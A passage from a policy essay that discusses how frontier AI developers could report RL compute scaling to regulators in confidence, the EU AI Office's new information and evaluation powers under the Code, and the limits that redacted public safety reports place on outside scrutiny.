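Much of this is commercially sensitive, but a developer doesn't have to publish all of it. Reporting compute as a multiple of the amount used at the first test is enough to check the shape of a curve. OpenAI's chart for o1 and o3 used relative amounts like these. The developer could share the absolute figures, future plans and dangerous test tasks with a regulator or auditor in confidence.

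The EU has part of this system in place. Companies that follow the Code must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, so the office should see their estimated dates. Since 2 August 2026, the office has also been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Martino Lena points out that companies still partly define what counts as safe and do not have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing.

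The public will see much less. Under the Code, companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when a model could pose more risk than those already on the EU market and publication is necessary to assess or reduce that risk. CSET criticises this as a significant limit on public scrutiny. Anthropic may redact technical details of its models and training methods from its Risk Reports, and these would include most of what an outsider needs to check an RL curve. If a heavily redacted report covers a model past the research threshold, at least one outside reviewer must examine a nearly unredacted version, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. At the faster growth rate, RL compute would increase by almost 80% in that time.
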